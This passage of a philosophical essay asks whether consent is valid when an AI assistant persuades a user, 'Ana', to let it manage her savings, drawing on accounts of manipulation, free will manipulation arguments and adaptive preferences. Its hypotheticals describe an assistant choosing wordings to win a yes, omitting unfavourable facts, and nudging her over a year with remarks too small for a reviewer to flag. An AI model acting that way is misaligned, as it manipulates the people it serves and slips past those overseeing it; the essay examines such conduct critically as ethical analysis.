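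That reply is a large concession about consent. Byrnes wants a definition precise enough to build into an AI's motives, and his current guess is that none exists. Someone judging Ana's consent only needs to sort cases reasonably well, and the history of a word's associations does not prevent that.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks there probably is a precise concept to find. In his reply to Byrnes's post, he argues that general intelligence works by breaking problems into smaller ones and passing them to other parts of the same system. Each part could often do its own job better by taking over the others, but if the parts did this freely, the system could not solve complicated problems. He concludes that any very capable AI must have some way of keeping its parts from manipulating one another, and he guesses that there is one natural way to do it.

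Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He says a person hurrying to dry a sweater before an evening out still has the evening at the back of their mind. Wentworth answers that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. He also admits that his argument doesn't say what the concept is. Even if Wentworth is right, his argument may not help Ana much, because the parts of one system share a purpose that manipulation would defeat, while an asker that wants Ana's money may lose nothing by manipulating her.

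### What a yes shows about the person

Another of Byrnes's readers proposed testing whether the outcome depends on who is listening, which doesn't require settling the free will question. Suppose an AI wants a future full of pink ponies. It will tailor its arguments to each listener until everyone wants pink ponies, including people who hate horses. An observer can predict the result without knowing anything about the listener. If the AI were giving honest counsel, different listeners might reach different conclusions.

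Probability theory gives a way to measure this. The evidential value of a yes is how much more likely a yes is from someone who would endorse the proposal under fair conditions than from someone who would not. As a formula, it is a likelihood ratio:

evidential value = P(yes, if the person would endorse) ÷ P(yes, if the person would not)

By Bayes's rule, the odds that someone who has said yes would endorse the proposal equal the odds before they answered, multiplied by this ratio. The invented figures below assume that the odds before they answered were even.

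| Asker | Endorsers who say yes | Others who say yes | Evidential value of a yes | Chance of endorsement after a yes | Chance of endorsement after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% | 20% |
| Optimizing for a yes | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% | 17% |

If the optimizing asker approaches 100 people who would endorse the proposal and 100 who would not, 98 of the first group and 90 of the second say yes. Of those 188 people, 98 would endorse the proposal, which is where the 52% comes from. Before hearing a person's answer, an observer would have put the chance that the person would endorse the proposal at 50%.

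A refusal is still evidence that a person would not endorse the proposal. Only 12 of the 200 people refuse the optimizing asker, and 10 of them would not endorse it. Their refusals are slightly better evidence than refusals given to the neutral asker, because so few people refuse the optimizing asker without a real objection.

A yes obtained by a highly persuasive asker can still be good evidence that the person would endorse the proposal. An asker that explained a proposal unusually well might get a yes from 95% of the people who would endorse it and only 10% of those who wouldn't. The yes would then have an evidential value of 9.5, meaning it is 9.5 times as likely from someone in the first group, and it would raise a 50% probability of endorsement to about 90%. Persuasion weakens this evidence when it produces agreement whether or not the person would endorse the proposal.

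How strongly Ana's yes indicates that she would endorse the arrangement depends on how many of the people who agree would endorse it, which her two percentages don't show. Suppose 40 of every 100 people like her would endorse it, and all 40 say yes to either wording. Nobody else would then agree to the second wording, so a yes to it would show that she would endorse the arrangement. The first wording would also win over 50 people who would not endorse the arrangement, so a yes to that wording would raise the chance of endorsement only from 40% to 44%.

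A person's yes can be their own even when it is poor evidence. An asker might make a plain request whenever it predicts a yes, and otherwise send a message that never fails. Everyone would agree, so the evidential value of a yes would be exactly 1, and a judge could learn nothing from the answer alone. Yet some of those people, like Jones, would have decided for their own reasons without interference. To identify them, the judge would need a record of what the asker predicted and which message it sent.

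The ratio can also miss cases where the asker changes the person beforehand. If a year of conversation has given Ana a lasting wish to hand over her savings, she may now endorse the arrangement under any conditions, even fair ones. Her yes would then be excellent evidence of what she wants, but it would not show whether she or the assistant was responsible for that wish.

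## Deciding whether the influence used spoils the consent

Ana's assistant did not lie to her or threaten her, so anyone who thinks its influence spoiled her consent will probably call that influence manipulation. They would then have to show that an asker can manipulate someone with true statements and that this kind of manipulation makes consent invalid, both of which philosophers disagree about.

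### Five accounts of manipulation

The simplest account, that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, fits little of what people call manipulation. It would fit subliminal advertising if that worked as people imagine, with a hidden message making them want a Coke before they had thought about it. But tactics such as nagging and guilt trips don't bypass deliberation completely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its March 2026 revision. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation.

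Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives an example that fits this definition well. A 90-year-old patient insists on a scarce and expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile. To avoid refusing openly, the doctor quotes the treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate, and she decides against it without knowing that the wording determined her choice.

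Open manipulation is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions home buyers who smell fresh cookies at a viewing and know what the agent is doing, but find the house more appealing anyway. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden puts the burden on its victims, who will be told they should have been more alert.

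*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries, for example, to give someone a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or to get them to pay too much attention to something that matters little. The standard example is Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. But teenagers who badger a friend into smoking may not have tricked him about anything.

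Cases like the smoking teenager suggest that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago is a counterexample, since he manipulates people without this sort of pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

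Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators are indifferent to whether they show the other person good reasons. They choose a method because it works, not because they want to reveal reasons. A recommender system that displays whatever holds people's attention is manipulative in this sense, even if everything it displays is true. The job interview is a problem for this proposal too, because a candidate chooses a suit for its effect, yet Klenk cites dressing up for an interview as an influence that doesn't look like manipulation. A defender could reply that the suit does reveal a small reason, namely that the candidate takes the interview seriously.

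Some philosophers have stopped trying to define manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to find the feature of an influence that makes people complain of manipulation, and ask whether such influence is objectionable. This approach seems sensible for an AI that uses only true statements.

### Forty true claims

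Suppose Ana hesitates, and the assistant replies with 40 true and relevant claims about fees, returns and her own record with money. Checking them all would take her ten hours, at 15 minutes each, but she says yes the same evening. This case is only slightly exaggerated, because AI's measured advantage over human persuaders comes largely from supplying more information.

| Account | Is this manipulation? |
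|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, because Ana thinks about the claims even though she can't check them |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she could not easily find out how the assistant chose them |
| Trickery | Yes, if the assistant meant them to mislead her or to distract her from something more important |
| Pressure | No, unless the assistant was trying to wear her down |
| Indifference | Yes, if it sent 40 claims because 40 would get a yes, and not to inform her |

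Ana might complain that the assistant selected its facts, sent too many, or tailored them to her. The complaint about selection is the most serious. If 100 facts bear on the decision, 40 in favor and 60 against, and the assistant mentions only the 40 in favor, Ana could spend her ten hours checking those 40, find no mistakes, and still have a false picture of the proposal.

If the assistant wants her to have that false impression, it is deceiving her. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of a car seller who answers a buyer's question about mechanical problems by truthfully saying that the car drives very smoothly. This is called paltering.

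An asker might also leave things out with better motives. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines a woman arguing for abortion rights who avoids mentioning certain facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead her friend to the wrong conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and considers it wrong, because the friend would want to decide based on all the evidence he would find relevant.

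He makes exceptions for leading with one's best points and for leaving something out for lack of time. One-sided argument also doesn't count as rational manipulation if the listener has compelling reason to expect it, as with a salesperson or a lawyer. These exceptions wouldn't help Ana's assistant much if it left out the 60 facts. Lack of time is a weaker excuse over long or repeated conversations, and the assistant has had a year. Ana also has no compelling reason to expect her own assistant to argue like a salesperson.

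Giving someone a large number of true statements doesn't seem wrong in itself, since an honest prospectus also contains more than most investors will ever check. It becomes a problem when the person can no longer weigh the reasons. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* describes someone choosing between two diets, each with factual and scientific arguments for it. They can't tell which arguments are stronger, so the choice depends on small things, such as which side they hear first. An assistant that someone talks to every day can usually make sure they hear its side first.

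A large supply of arguments may also crowd out the person's own thinking. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, reports the philosopher George Tsai's view that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of someone's reasoning and makes it harder for them to reason independently. The article itself takes the more common view that merely offering someone arguments, without manipulation, is not paternalistic. That view is easier to accept for a doctor with three arguments than for a system that has 40 ready before the person has thought of one.

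Personalization can help Ana, just as a good teacher helps a pupil by choosing examples that suit them. But it can also harm her. If the assistant knows that she worries far too much about bank failures, it can choose true facts about them and leave her to exaggerate their importance. Noggle's account covers this case well, because the trick works through what she pays attention to and doesn't require her to believe anything false.

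### Can a sound argument manipulate?

Gorin thinks that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons. In his example, Jacques believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James hasn't clouded Jacques's judgment with emotion or exploited a bias, and Jacques's action is rational given his beliefs. James still seems to have manipulated him.

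Others hold that appealing to reason is enough to make influence fair. Daniel Dennett has argued that influence isn't manipulative as long as it involves the person's rationality. *Why having one’s rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* replies that many things implicitly affect people's reasoning, and that a manipulator can adjust them. Ana Nettel and Georges Roque, whom Breakey discusses, defend argument because it persuades people with their own acceptance and consent. Breakey generally agrees, except when arguers suppress evidence, because the listener hasn't consented to that.

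Mitchell and Douglas (2024) take a middle position. They keep the term "rational persuasion" for influence that works only by giving people reasons they recognize, but argue that some rational persuasion is still wrong and that online settings are especially conducive to the wrongful kind.

Gorin's example is convincing, but it casts doubt on the idea that manipulation always spoils consent. Suppose James had used equally sound arguments to persuade Jacques to sell him a house. Jacques would have thought carefully and acted on his own values. If anything is wrong with his consent, it must have to do with James.

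### Why manipulation would make consent invalid

Manipulating someone may be wrong without making their consent invalid. Some bioethicists hold that all manipulation disrespects people's autonomy but that only deceptive manipulation invalidates the consent it produces. To decide which kinds of manipulation invalidate consent, one needs to know why any kind would.

One explanation for why manipulation might spoil consent is that it damages the person's decision. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) notes that philosophers have largely assumed that the power to consent rests on autonomy, the power to determine one's actions by desires one endorses on reflection, though she thinks bodily integrity matters too. A manipulated person seems to lack some of that control. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choice, and so doesn't take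 away their autonomy.

Another difficulty is that people can decide just as badly without being manipulated. A man who misreads an honest prospectus may understand the investment no better than a man whose broker confused him on purpose, yet most people would hold only the first to his agreement.

The two differ in the broker's conduct, and the rival explanation starts there. An asker who gets consent by wronging someone may not rely on it, as in Dougherty's principle about the duties of whoever receives consent. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (2019), also by Dougherty, applies the idea to penalties. Consent is normally invalid if it results from someone attaching a penalty to refusal and the person consenting has a legitimate complaint about how the penalty affects their incentives.

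If the principle were extended to manipulation, a judge would ask whether the person can legitimately complain about how the asker influenced them. The judge would then need an independent way to tell which complaints are legitimate. That may be difficult if Sophie Gibert is correct that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right, because the judge would have to identify that right.

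### Three cases that divide the explanations

Sometimes nobody intends the manipulation. A company's software tries out thousands of requests on customers and keeps whichever gets the most agreement. The winning request works by making people anxious, and nobody at the company has read it. On the first explanation, the customers' consent is invalid because their decisions are as badly damaged as if a salesman had frightened them deliberately. The second explanation requires that somebody wronged them, and it is unclear who. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk introduce a chapter arguing that manipulation by systems built to maximize engagement can emerge without being traceable to any individual's intentions. A defender of the second explanation could still blame the company for carelessness, which seems fair because the company collects the agreements and could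 have read the request.

*Somebody else does it.* Suppose Ana's cousin has spent a month playing on her fear of a poor old age. The assistant, which knows nothing about this, asks her plainly and gets a yes. There is a parallel debate about coercion. *Consenting under Third-Party Coercion* (2022) describes the view that a coerced person isn't really making the decision herself, so her consent is invalid no matter who coerced her. Applied to the cousin, that view makes Ana's consent invalid. If only the asker's own wrongs count, her consent is valid. (Dougherty's principle about penalties, as worded, covers those that "someone" imposes, which could include a third party.)

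The best answer may be that Ana's consent is invalid but the assistant is excused until it finds out about the cousin. After that it would have to ask Ana again. If the assistant's ignorance made the consent valid, a company could use one system to frighten people and another, which knew nothing about the first, to ask for their consent.

Some people who say yes to the assistant's first wording would also have said yes to the second. If the more persuasive wording played no part in someone's thinking, their decision is undamaged. Their consent is also valid under the second explanation, unless that explanation bars an asker from benefiting even from failed manipulation. That version seems too strict, because it would cancel an agreement that the manipulation did nothing to produce.

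The harder case is someone who agrees because of the manipulation but would have agreed without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, is manipulation. If he is right, the manipulation damaged this person's decision even though their answer would have been the same without it.

### Ana's yes

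Considered only as a decision, Ana's yes to the original request seems to meet the usual conditions for valid consent. If a bank clerk had read her the same words from a standard form, she would presumably have given the same answer for the same reasons, and few people would call that consent invalid. She would probably have said no to the second wording, but that isn't a good reason to treat no as her real answer, because it would have depended on the wording too.

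Unlike the clerk, the assistant chose the wording that was more likely to get a yes, which is manipulation on Klenk's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the sort of excuse the assistant could offer, that any wording would have had some effect. It gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

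Breakey's "sunlight test" is whether a method would still work if the other person understood it. If the assistant had told Ana that it preferred this wording because it made her 50 percentage points more likely to agree, she would have had good reason to ask for the other wording. The wording also probably explains her answer, since by the assistant's predictions, most people like her who agreed when asked this way would have refused if asked the other way.

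Ana's complaint therefore seems legitimate, and her yes should not give the assistant permission to manage her money. A salesperson who chose words in the same way would have a better defense, because Ana would have known to be on her guard. The first explanation is still needed for cases like the frightened customers, whose decisions would be damaged even if nobody had been careless. Millum (2014) allows that in cases of coercion, the degree of pressure and the presence of wrongdoing may both affect whether consent is valid, and the same is probably true of manipulation.

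## Applying the free will debate's manipulation arguments

Ana's assistant chose words that suited the woman it was talking to. A more capable system might instead change the woman so that she sincerely wanted to hand over her savings and would agree however the request was worded. Philosophers have argued for decades about people altered in this way, but in debates about free will that seldom mentioned consent.

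The argument starts from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely, and be responsible for what they do, even if determinism were true, while incompatibilists deny this.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, argues from four stories about Professor Plum, who kills a person named White for selfish reasons. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, summarizes them roughly as follows:

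1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum considers whether to kill White. This makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been, and he decides to do it.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at birth to reason selfishly much of the time. Years later he has a chance to kill White and takes it.
3. Plum grows up in a community that encourages selfish reasoning, and its influence leads him to kill White.
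4. Plum grows up in a community that is not especially selfish. Ordinary causes, going back to before his birth, determine that he will kill White.

Plum's mind works much like other people's. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom writes that Plum, in the button story, has no irresistible urge, approves of the desire he acts on, and would have decided differently if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Pereboom imagines that the neuroscientists measure selfishness in units and induce exactly 15, the minimum needed for Plum to kill White. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large raise, the minimum would have been 16, and he would not have killed White.

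Compatibilists usually base responsibility on conditions like these. Pereboom still expects readers to feel that Plum is not to blame when somebody pressed a button to get this decision. He then argues that no difference between one story and the next matters to responsibility, so Plum is not to blame in the last one either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every story. In a deterministic world, that would excuse everyone else too. Pereboom admits that a compatibilist who reacts differently to the stories isn't being irrational.

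Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses a single comparison. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. Because she knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, she can create a zygote that will grow into a man named Ernie, who will think carefully and then do what brings the event about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* compares Ernie with Bert, who matches him atom for atom and acts in the same circumstances but wasn't created by a goddess. If Ernie isn't free, it is hard to see how Bert could be.

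Both arguments have the same structure:

1. The engineered person does not act freely.
2. No difference that matters to freedom separates the engineered person from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore ordinary people in a deterministic world do not act freely.

### Could the engineered person be free after all?

Some compatibilists deny that the engineered person is unfree, a response known as the hard-line reply. Michael McKenna starts with the ordinary Plum, arguing that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided about him. If Pereboom is right that the differences between the stories don't matter, that person should also be undecided about the Plum whose neuroscientists pressed a button.

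McKenna adds some real examples, which De Marco and Cyr describe in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. New parents and religious converts sometimes report that their values changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. Few people would excuse them from responsibility for everything they did afterward.

Harry Frankfurt accepts that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and says that this person would then be responsible for acting on it. On his structural account, responsibility depends only on how a person's desires fit together when she acts. If she wholeheartedly accepts the desire that moves her, it doesn't matter where the desire came from.

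The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares freedom on nonhistorical accounts to an object's weight, which doesn't depend on how the object came to have it. On a historical account, freedom is more like sunburn, because a burn that looks identical to a sunburn isn't one unless the sun caused it.

### Looking for a difference

The soft-line reply is that the engineered person does differ from everyone else in a relevant way. On historical accounts, the difference is how she acquired her values. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes a student named Beth, whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies and friends for her studies. When he can't persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, but she weighs her reasons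 and stays home.

Mele holds that someone in Beth's position is not autonomous, because she acquired values through a process that bypassed her ability to assess them, and she can't get rid of those values. Another student with the same values could be autonomous if she had acquired them in a way that left her able to assess and reject them.

John Christman also defends a historical account. He holds, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided she was thinking clearly and not deceiving herself.

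Other soft-liners look for the difference in another agent's control. According to Robyn Repko Waller, people deserve less blame or praise for an action when someone else intended them to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless they arranged the intervention themselves. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) test views of this kind against a large set of examples. In one, an electromagnetic storm replaces the values of a gentle woman named Natalie while she sleeps, and the next day she murders a neighbor. If Natalie isn't responsible, the reason can't be another agent's control, since no other agent was involved. Mele's account covers Natalie but has trouble with Ernie, because Diana finished her work before Ernie had any abilities to bypass.

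Turyn argues that the neuroscientists' button masks Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons, whereas determinism alone does not. Masking interferes with an ability or tendency without removing it, as bubble wrap stops a glass from breaking although the glass is still fragile. Masking comes in degrees, just as bubble wrap can be thicker or thinner, so this reply might apply to influences much weaker than the button.

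The standard incompatibilist answer to soft-line replies is to try to describe a new engineered person who meets whatever condition the compatibilist says the first one fails to meet.

### Responsibility by degrees

In *A new approach to manipulation arguments*, Patrick Todd argues that incompatibilists have been trying to prove more than they need to, because they only have to show that manipulation reduces responsibility. If Ernie is less blameworthy because of how Diana made him, and he doesn't differ from Bert in any relevant way, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept this conclusion, though De Marco and Cyr report that Hannah Tierney and Justin Capes have argued that they can.

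Compatibilists can also defend their view by appealing to degrees of blame. In *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness* (2018), Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum is to blame in the button story, but less so than an ordinary murderer, because doing the right thing was harder for him. They measure the difficulty by how rarely he would refrain from killing in similar situations.

### Four versions of Ana

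Four versions of Ana's case allow the same comparisons for consent. In each, she agrees to let the assistant manage her $200,000.

In the most extreme version, the system rewires Ana's brain overnight. She wakes with a strong, surprising wish for someone else to manage her money, thinks it over, and says yes. In another version, the system produces the same wish over a year of conversation, through remarks she can hear and answer. In the original version, it leaves her values alone and picks the more persuasive of its two wordings. In the last version, Ana has the wish because her parents hated dealing with money and left it to advisers. Nobody was trying to prepare her for this request, and the system asks her plainly.

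The table shows whether her yes is fully her own on each view.

| View | Rewired overnight | Guided for a year | One chosen wording | Ordinary upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibilism, if determinism is true | No | No | No | No |
| Frankfurt's structural account | Yes, if she wholeheartedly accepts the wish | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
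| Mele's historical account | No | Only if she could assess and reject the values it encouraged | Yes, since her values are unchanged | Yes, unless her parents indoctrinated her |
| Another agent's control | No | No, if the system brought about the yes it wanted | Less than fully | Yes, apart from any effect of the request |
| Difficulty of refusing | Much less than fully | Less, if refusing became harder | Less, if refusing became harder | Less, if refusing became harder |

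If Ana's upbringing gave her the same wish that the rewiring would have given her, refusing is just as hard in both cases, so the difficulty view can't explain why the rewiring seems so much worse.

Waller's view has a different problem. De Marco and Cyr object that it would make a man named Carl slightly less responsible for eating a Snickers bar because a friend suggested it. The problem is more serious for consent, because people normally get consent by asking for it. Anyone who asks hoping for a yes, and gets one, has intended that answer and helped bring it about. On Waller's view, the other person's consent would then be a little less her own, even if the asker had been scrupulously fair.

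Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's version avoids much of this trouble. It traces an action to whatever predicts it most reliably across changes in circumstances. When the assistant tries to get a yes, 90 of 100 people like Ana say yes. If it had tried to get a no, its less persuasive wording would have led 60 of them to say no. Ana's own decision predicts much better whether she will sign, so by this test she is still the source of her signature.

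A far more capable system might be able to get whichever answer it aimed for. If Ana's sister were going to phone with doubts, the system would foresee the call and change its approach. The system's goal might then predict the signature better than Ana's decision did, because a phone call could still change her decision. On this view, a large enough capability gap can make the asker the source of the person's yes. That captures much of what is disturbing about a superhuman persuader, though a system with this power could still choose to ask plainly instead of using it.

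### Blame and permission may come apart

All these views are about responsibility, and Ana might be responsible for saying yes even if her yes didn't give the assistant permission. A man whose friend talks him into robbing a shop is still responsible for the robbery. But if the friend uses the same methods to talk him into lending his car, the man's responsibility for agreeing doesn't settle whether the friend may take it.

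De Marco and Cyr report that John Martin Fischer thinks our discomfort about manipulated people is a response to their loss of autonomy, which responsibility doesn't require. But many philosophers think the power to consent rests on autonomy. If Fischer and these philosophers are right, a hard-liner could prove that the rewired Ana is responsible for her answer without showing that her consent is valid.

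In another of Todd's arguments, God designs the world so that Ernie will kill someone. It would be very odd for God to blame Ernie. Todd concludes that Ernie isn't blameworthy, but others reply that he is, and that God is in no position to say so because of God's own part in the killing. The second answer suits consent rather well. Ana might owe her children an explanation for signing, but the assistant that engineered her signature could not use it as a defense. The result is similar under Dougherty's principle, by which people cannot rely on consent that their own breach of duty produced.

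### Whole characters and single decisions

The free will debate may seem too far from ordinary persuasion to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers of free will usually imagine manipulation that reprograms all or most of a person's mind, and that few people have studied how this relates to everyday manipulation.

That warning is fair for Ernie and Natalie, but Pereboom deliberately kept the button's effect small. It makes Plum more selfish for one decision and leaves his character unchanged. Pereboom compares it to a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without making them any less the agents of their actions. The single wording is therefore the closest match among the four versions of Ana, although it looks like the mildest.

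The wording still differs from the button in two ways. Ana hears the words and can think about them, whereas Plum doesn't know about the button. The neuroscientists are also certain of their result, whereas one in ten people like Ana would refuse even the more persuasive wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who give in to a sales pitch usually think they could have resisted it, and may blame themselves later. It is believable that Ana could have resisted, given that refusal rate, but it would be harder to believe if the rate were one in a million.

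In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie won't use his free will as she would like, if she really gave it to him. An asker's lack of such worry about Ana would be a bad sign, but not proof, since the husband who can predict which soup his wife will order isn't worried about her choice either.

The philosophers' examples don't require the outcome to be certain. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman, Paru, whose manipulators give her a murderer's values in a world where determinism is false. She might kill either of two neighbors or fall unconscious, and nothing settles in advance which will happen. She kills one of them, and still doesn't seem responsible. Cyr, in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, argues that such examples can pose a problem for every theory on which freedom requires determinism to be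 false. Someone judging Ana's consent therefore doesn't need to decide whether determinism is true, because a manipulator could undermine her choice either way.

### If nobody is free

If Pereboom is right about everyone, though, the Ana whose parents taught her to rely on advisers would be no freer than the Ana whom the system rewired, and neither would any patient who has ever agreed to an operation. Coates (2020) argues in *Hard incompatibilism and the participant attitude* that a view like this would leave us unable to make sense of why consent matters.

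Pereboom agrees that determinism would threaten moral obligation, and proposes to keep a weaker "ought" that recommends good conduct without demanding it. Since consent works by releasing people from duties, he would need a weaker substitute for consent as well. That substitute would presumably still have to treat the rewired Ana differently from the Ana with the unfortunate parents to be useful in deciding what an AI system may do to people. The incompatibilist's conclusion can't help with that decision, because it applies equally to both Anas.

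### What is left to decide about the year of conversation

Anyone ruling on these cases can be fairly confident that the rewired Ana's consent is invalid. It is invalid on Mele's account and on those that stress another agent's control, and Frankfurt's contrary view is about responsibility, not consent. If she grew up with the wish and the assistant asked her fairly, her consent is valid on every compatibilist view that doesn't count an ordinary request as interference.

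The year of conversation is harder to judge, and it is the version a real assistant could most easily bring about. Suppose the assistant kept planning notes, including a reminder to mention Ana's pension on evenings when she was tired. On Christman's account, her wish is her own only if she would have let it develop while knowing about that reminder, and she would probably have been furious. On Mele's account, the assistant might not be at fault, because a tired woman can still think about what she hears and reject it.

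## Judging consent that rests on desires the asker cultivated

Suppose that after its year of preparation, Ana's assistant asks her in plain words whether she would like it to manage her savings. She has wanted this for months, and she says yes. The wording did not influence her answer, so anyone who doubts her consent has to doubt her desire. Philosophers have long argued about when it is fair to doubt a person's desires, mostly in connection with poverty and oppression. They call desires formed in response to a person's circumstances adaptive preferences, and Kumar lists these among the real-life examples of his problem.

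### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the story against the utilitarian idea that a society should aim to satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster adds that if desires adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Consent would have a similar problem if an asker could produce any desire it liked, because people would then agree to anything.

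Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, defines adaptive preferences more narrowly. He describes a teenager who most wants to be a great composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and chooses philosophy over law. If she always ranked philosophy above law, she is taking her second choice. Her preference is adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Enoch finds something irrational in this, since she has learned nothing new about philosophy or composing. It is a little like believing that the number of stars is even because someone has paid you to.

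Her consent can still be fully valid. If she lets a friend take her instruments because she now prefers philosophy, the friend hasn't stolen them. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

### Which desires may other people discount?

A harder example is a woman in a very conservative community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Martha Nussbaum argues that satisfying desires deformed by deprivation doesn't make a person's life go better. Serene Khader would question a desire if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it arose in conditions bad for flourishing, and the person might give it up after reflection in better conditions.

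Both approaches depend on the desire being bad for the person who has it. They help little in Ana's case, because wanting someone competent to manage her savings is ordinary and might do her good.

Enoch looks at how the desire arose. He argues that if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad desires with good ones, the new desires still wouldn't be fully that person's own. He therefore holds that a desire is less than fully autonomous when an injustice toward the person helped to shape it. In his version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, the grapes belong to the fox, and Aesop puts them out of reach because he needs a story. This makes the fox's change of heart suspect, although his psychology is the same as in the original.

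The same goes for consent. If someone lied to the music lover about her talent, her permission to take the instruments may lack its full force, even if the person taking them is not the liar. But not every injustice in a desire's history matters. Enoch imagines being kidnapped, held for years in a room with a piano, and still loving to play after his release. That love is fully his, even though the kidnapping led to it.

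### Is it insulting to discount someone's desires?

The main objection is that this disrespects the people who have the desires. Telling the hungry woman that her wishes are not really her own seems to deny that she is a full agent, which insults someone who has already been harmed.

Enoch replies that the fault lies in her situation and in those who put her there, and that she may be fully responsible for what she does. He also doesn't think it is respectful to defer to a preference that someone's oppressors planted in her. But he concedes that in practice outsiders often can't tell an adaptive preference from a sensible choice among bad options, and that taking away a person's best remaining option would only make things worse. He also says that a flaw in someone's consent is not in itself a reason to interfere.

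The objection is strongest when an outsider wants to overrule the woman for her own good. It is weaker in Ana's case, where the restriction falls on the asker, who may not rely on her answer. Ana could still manage her own savings or hire somebody else. She would lose the arrangement she now wants, and that loss matters, but the alternative is to let the assistant benefit from having made her want it.

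### A year of small suggestions

Ana's assistant shaped her desire so that she would later grant it something. In the original fable, nobody arranged for the grapes to hang out of the fox's reach, and in Enoch's version Aesop arranged it but wanted nothing further from the fox. A person who adapts to poverty is at least responding to a fact about her life, whereas Ana's wish might reflect only what the assistant was trying to get from her.

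The assistant could have done this by making the alternative worse, for example by answering Ana's banking questions so slowly that managing her own money became a chore. She would then be choosing sensibly between her remaining options. On Enoch's view, she would be consenting to delegating rather than doing the chore herself, and that consent would not excuse the assistant for making it a chore.

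The assistant could also work on the desire directly. Suppose Ana's willingness to delegate starts at 35 out of 100 and she will say yes above 50. Each week the assistant makes one remark that adds a point, and 5 percent of the accumulated change fades, which is roughly how fast opinions drifted back after the policy experiments. After 52 weeks the change comes to about 19 points, so her willingness is about 54. Each remark has so little effect that someone reviewing any one conversation would probably find nothing wrong. If the assistant stopped once she had signed, her willingness would fall below 50 again within five weeks.

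These figures are invented, and the nearest evidence is of mixed quality. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss examples of wrongdoing with a chatbot that secretly aimed to change their judgments. When it argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale of immorality fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that their checks ruled this out, but the comparison ratings started near the middle, so a larger study with a better comparison would help.

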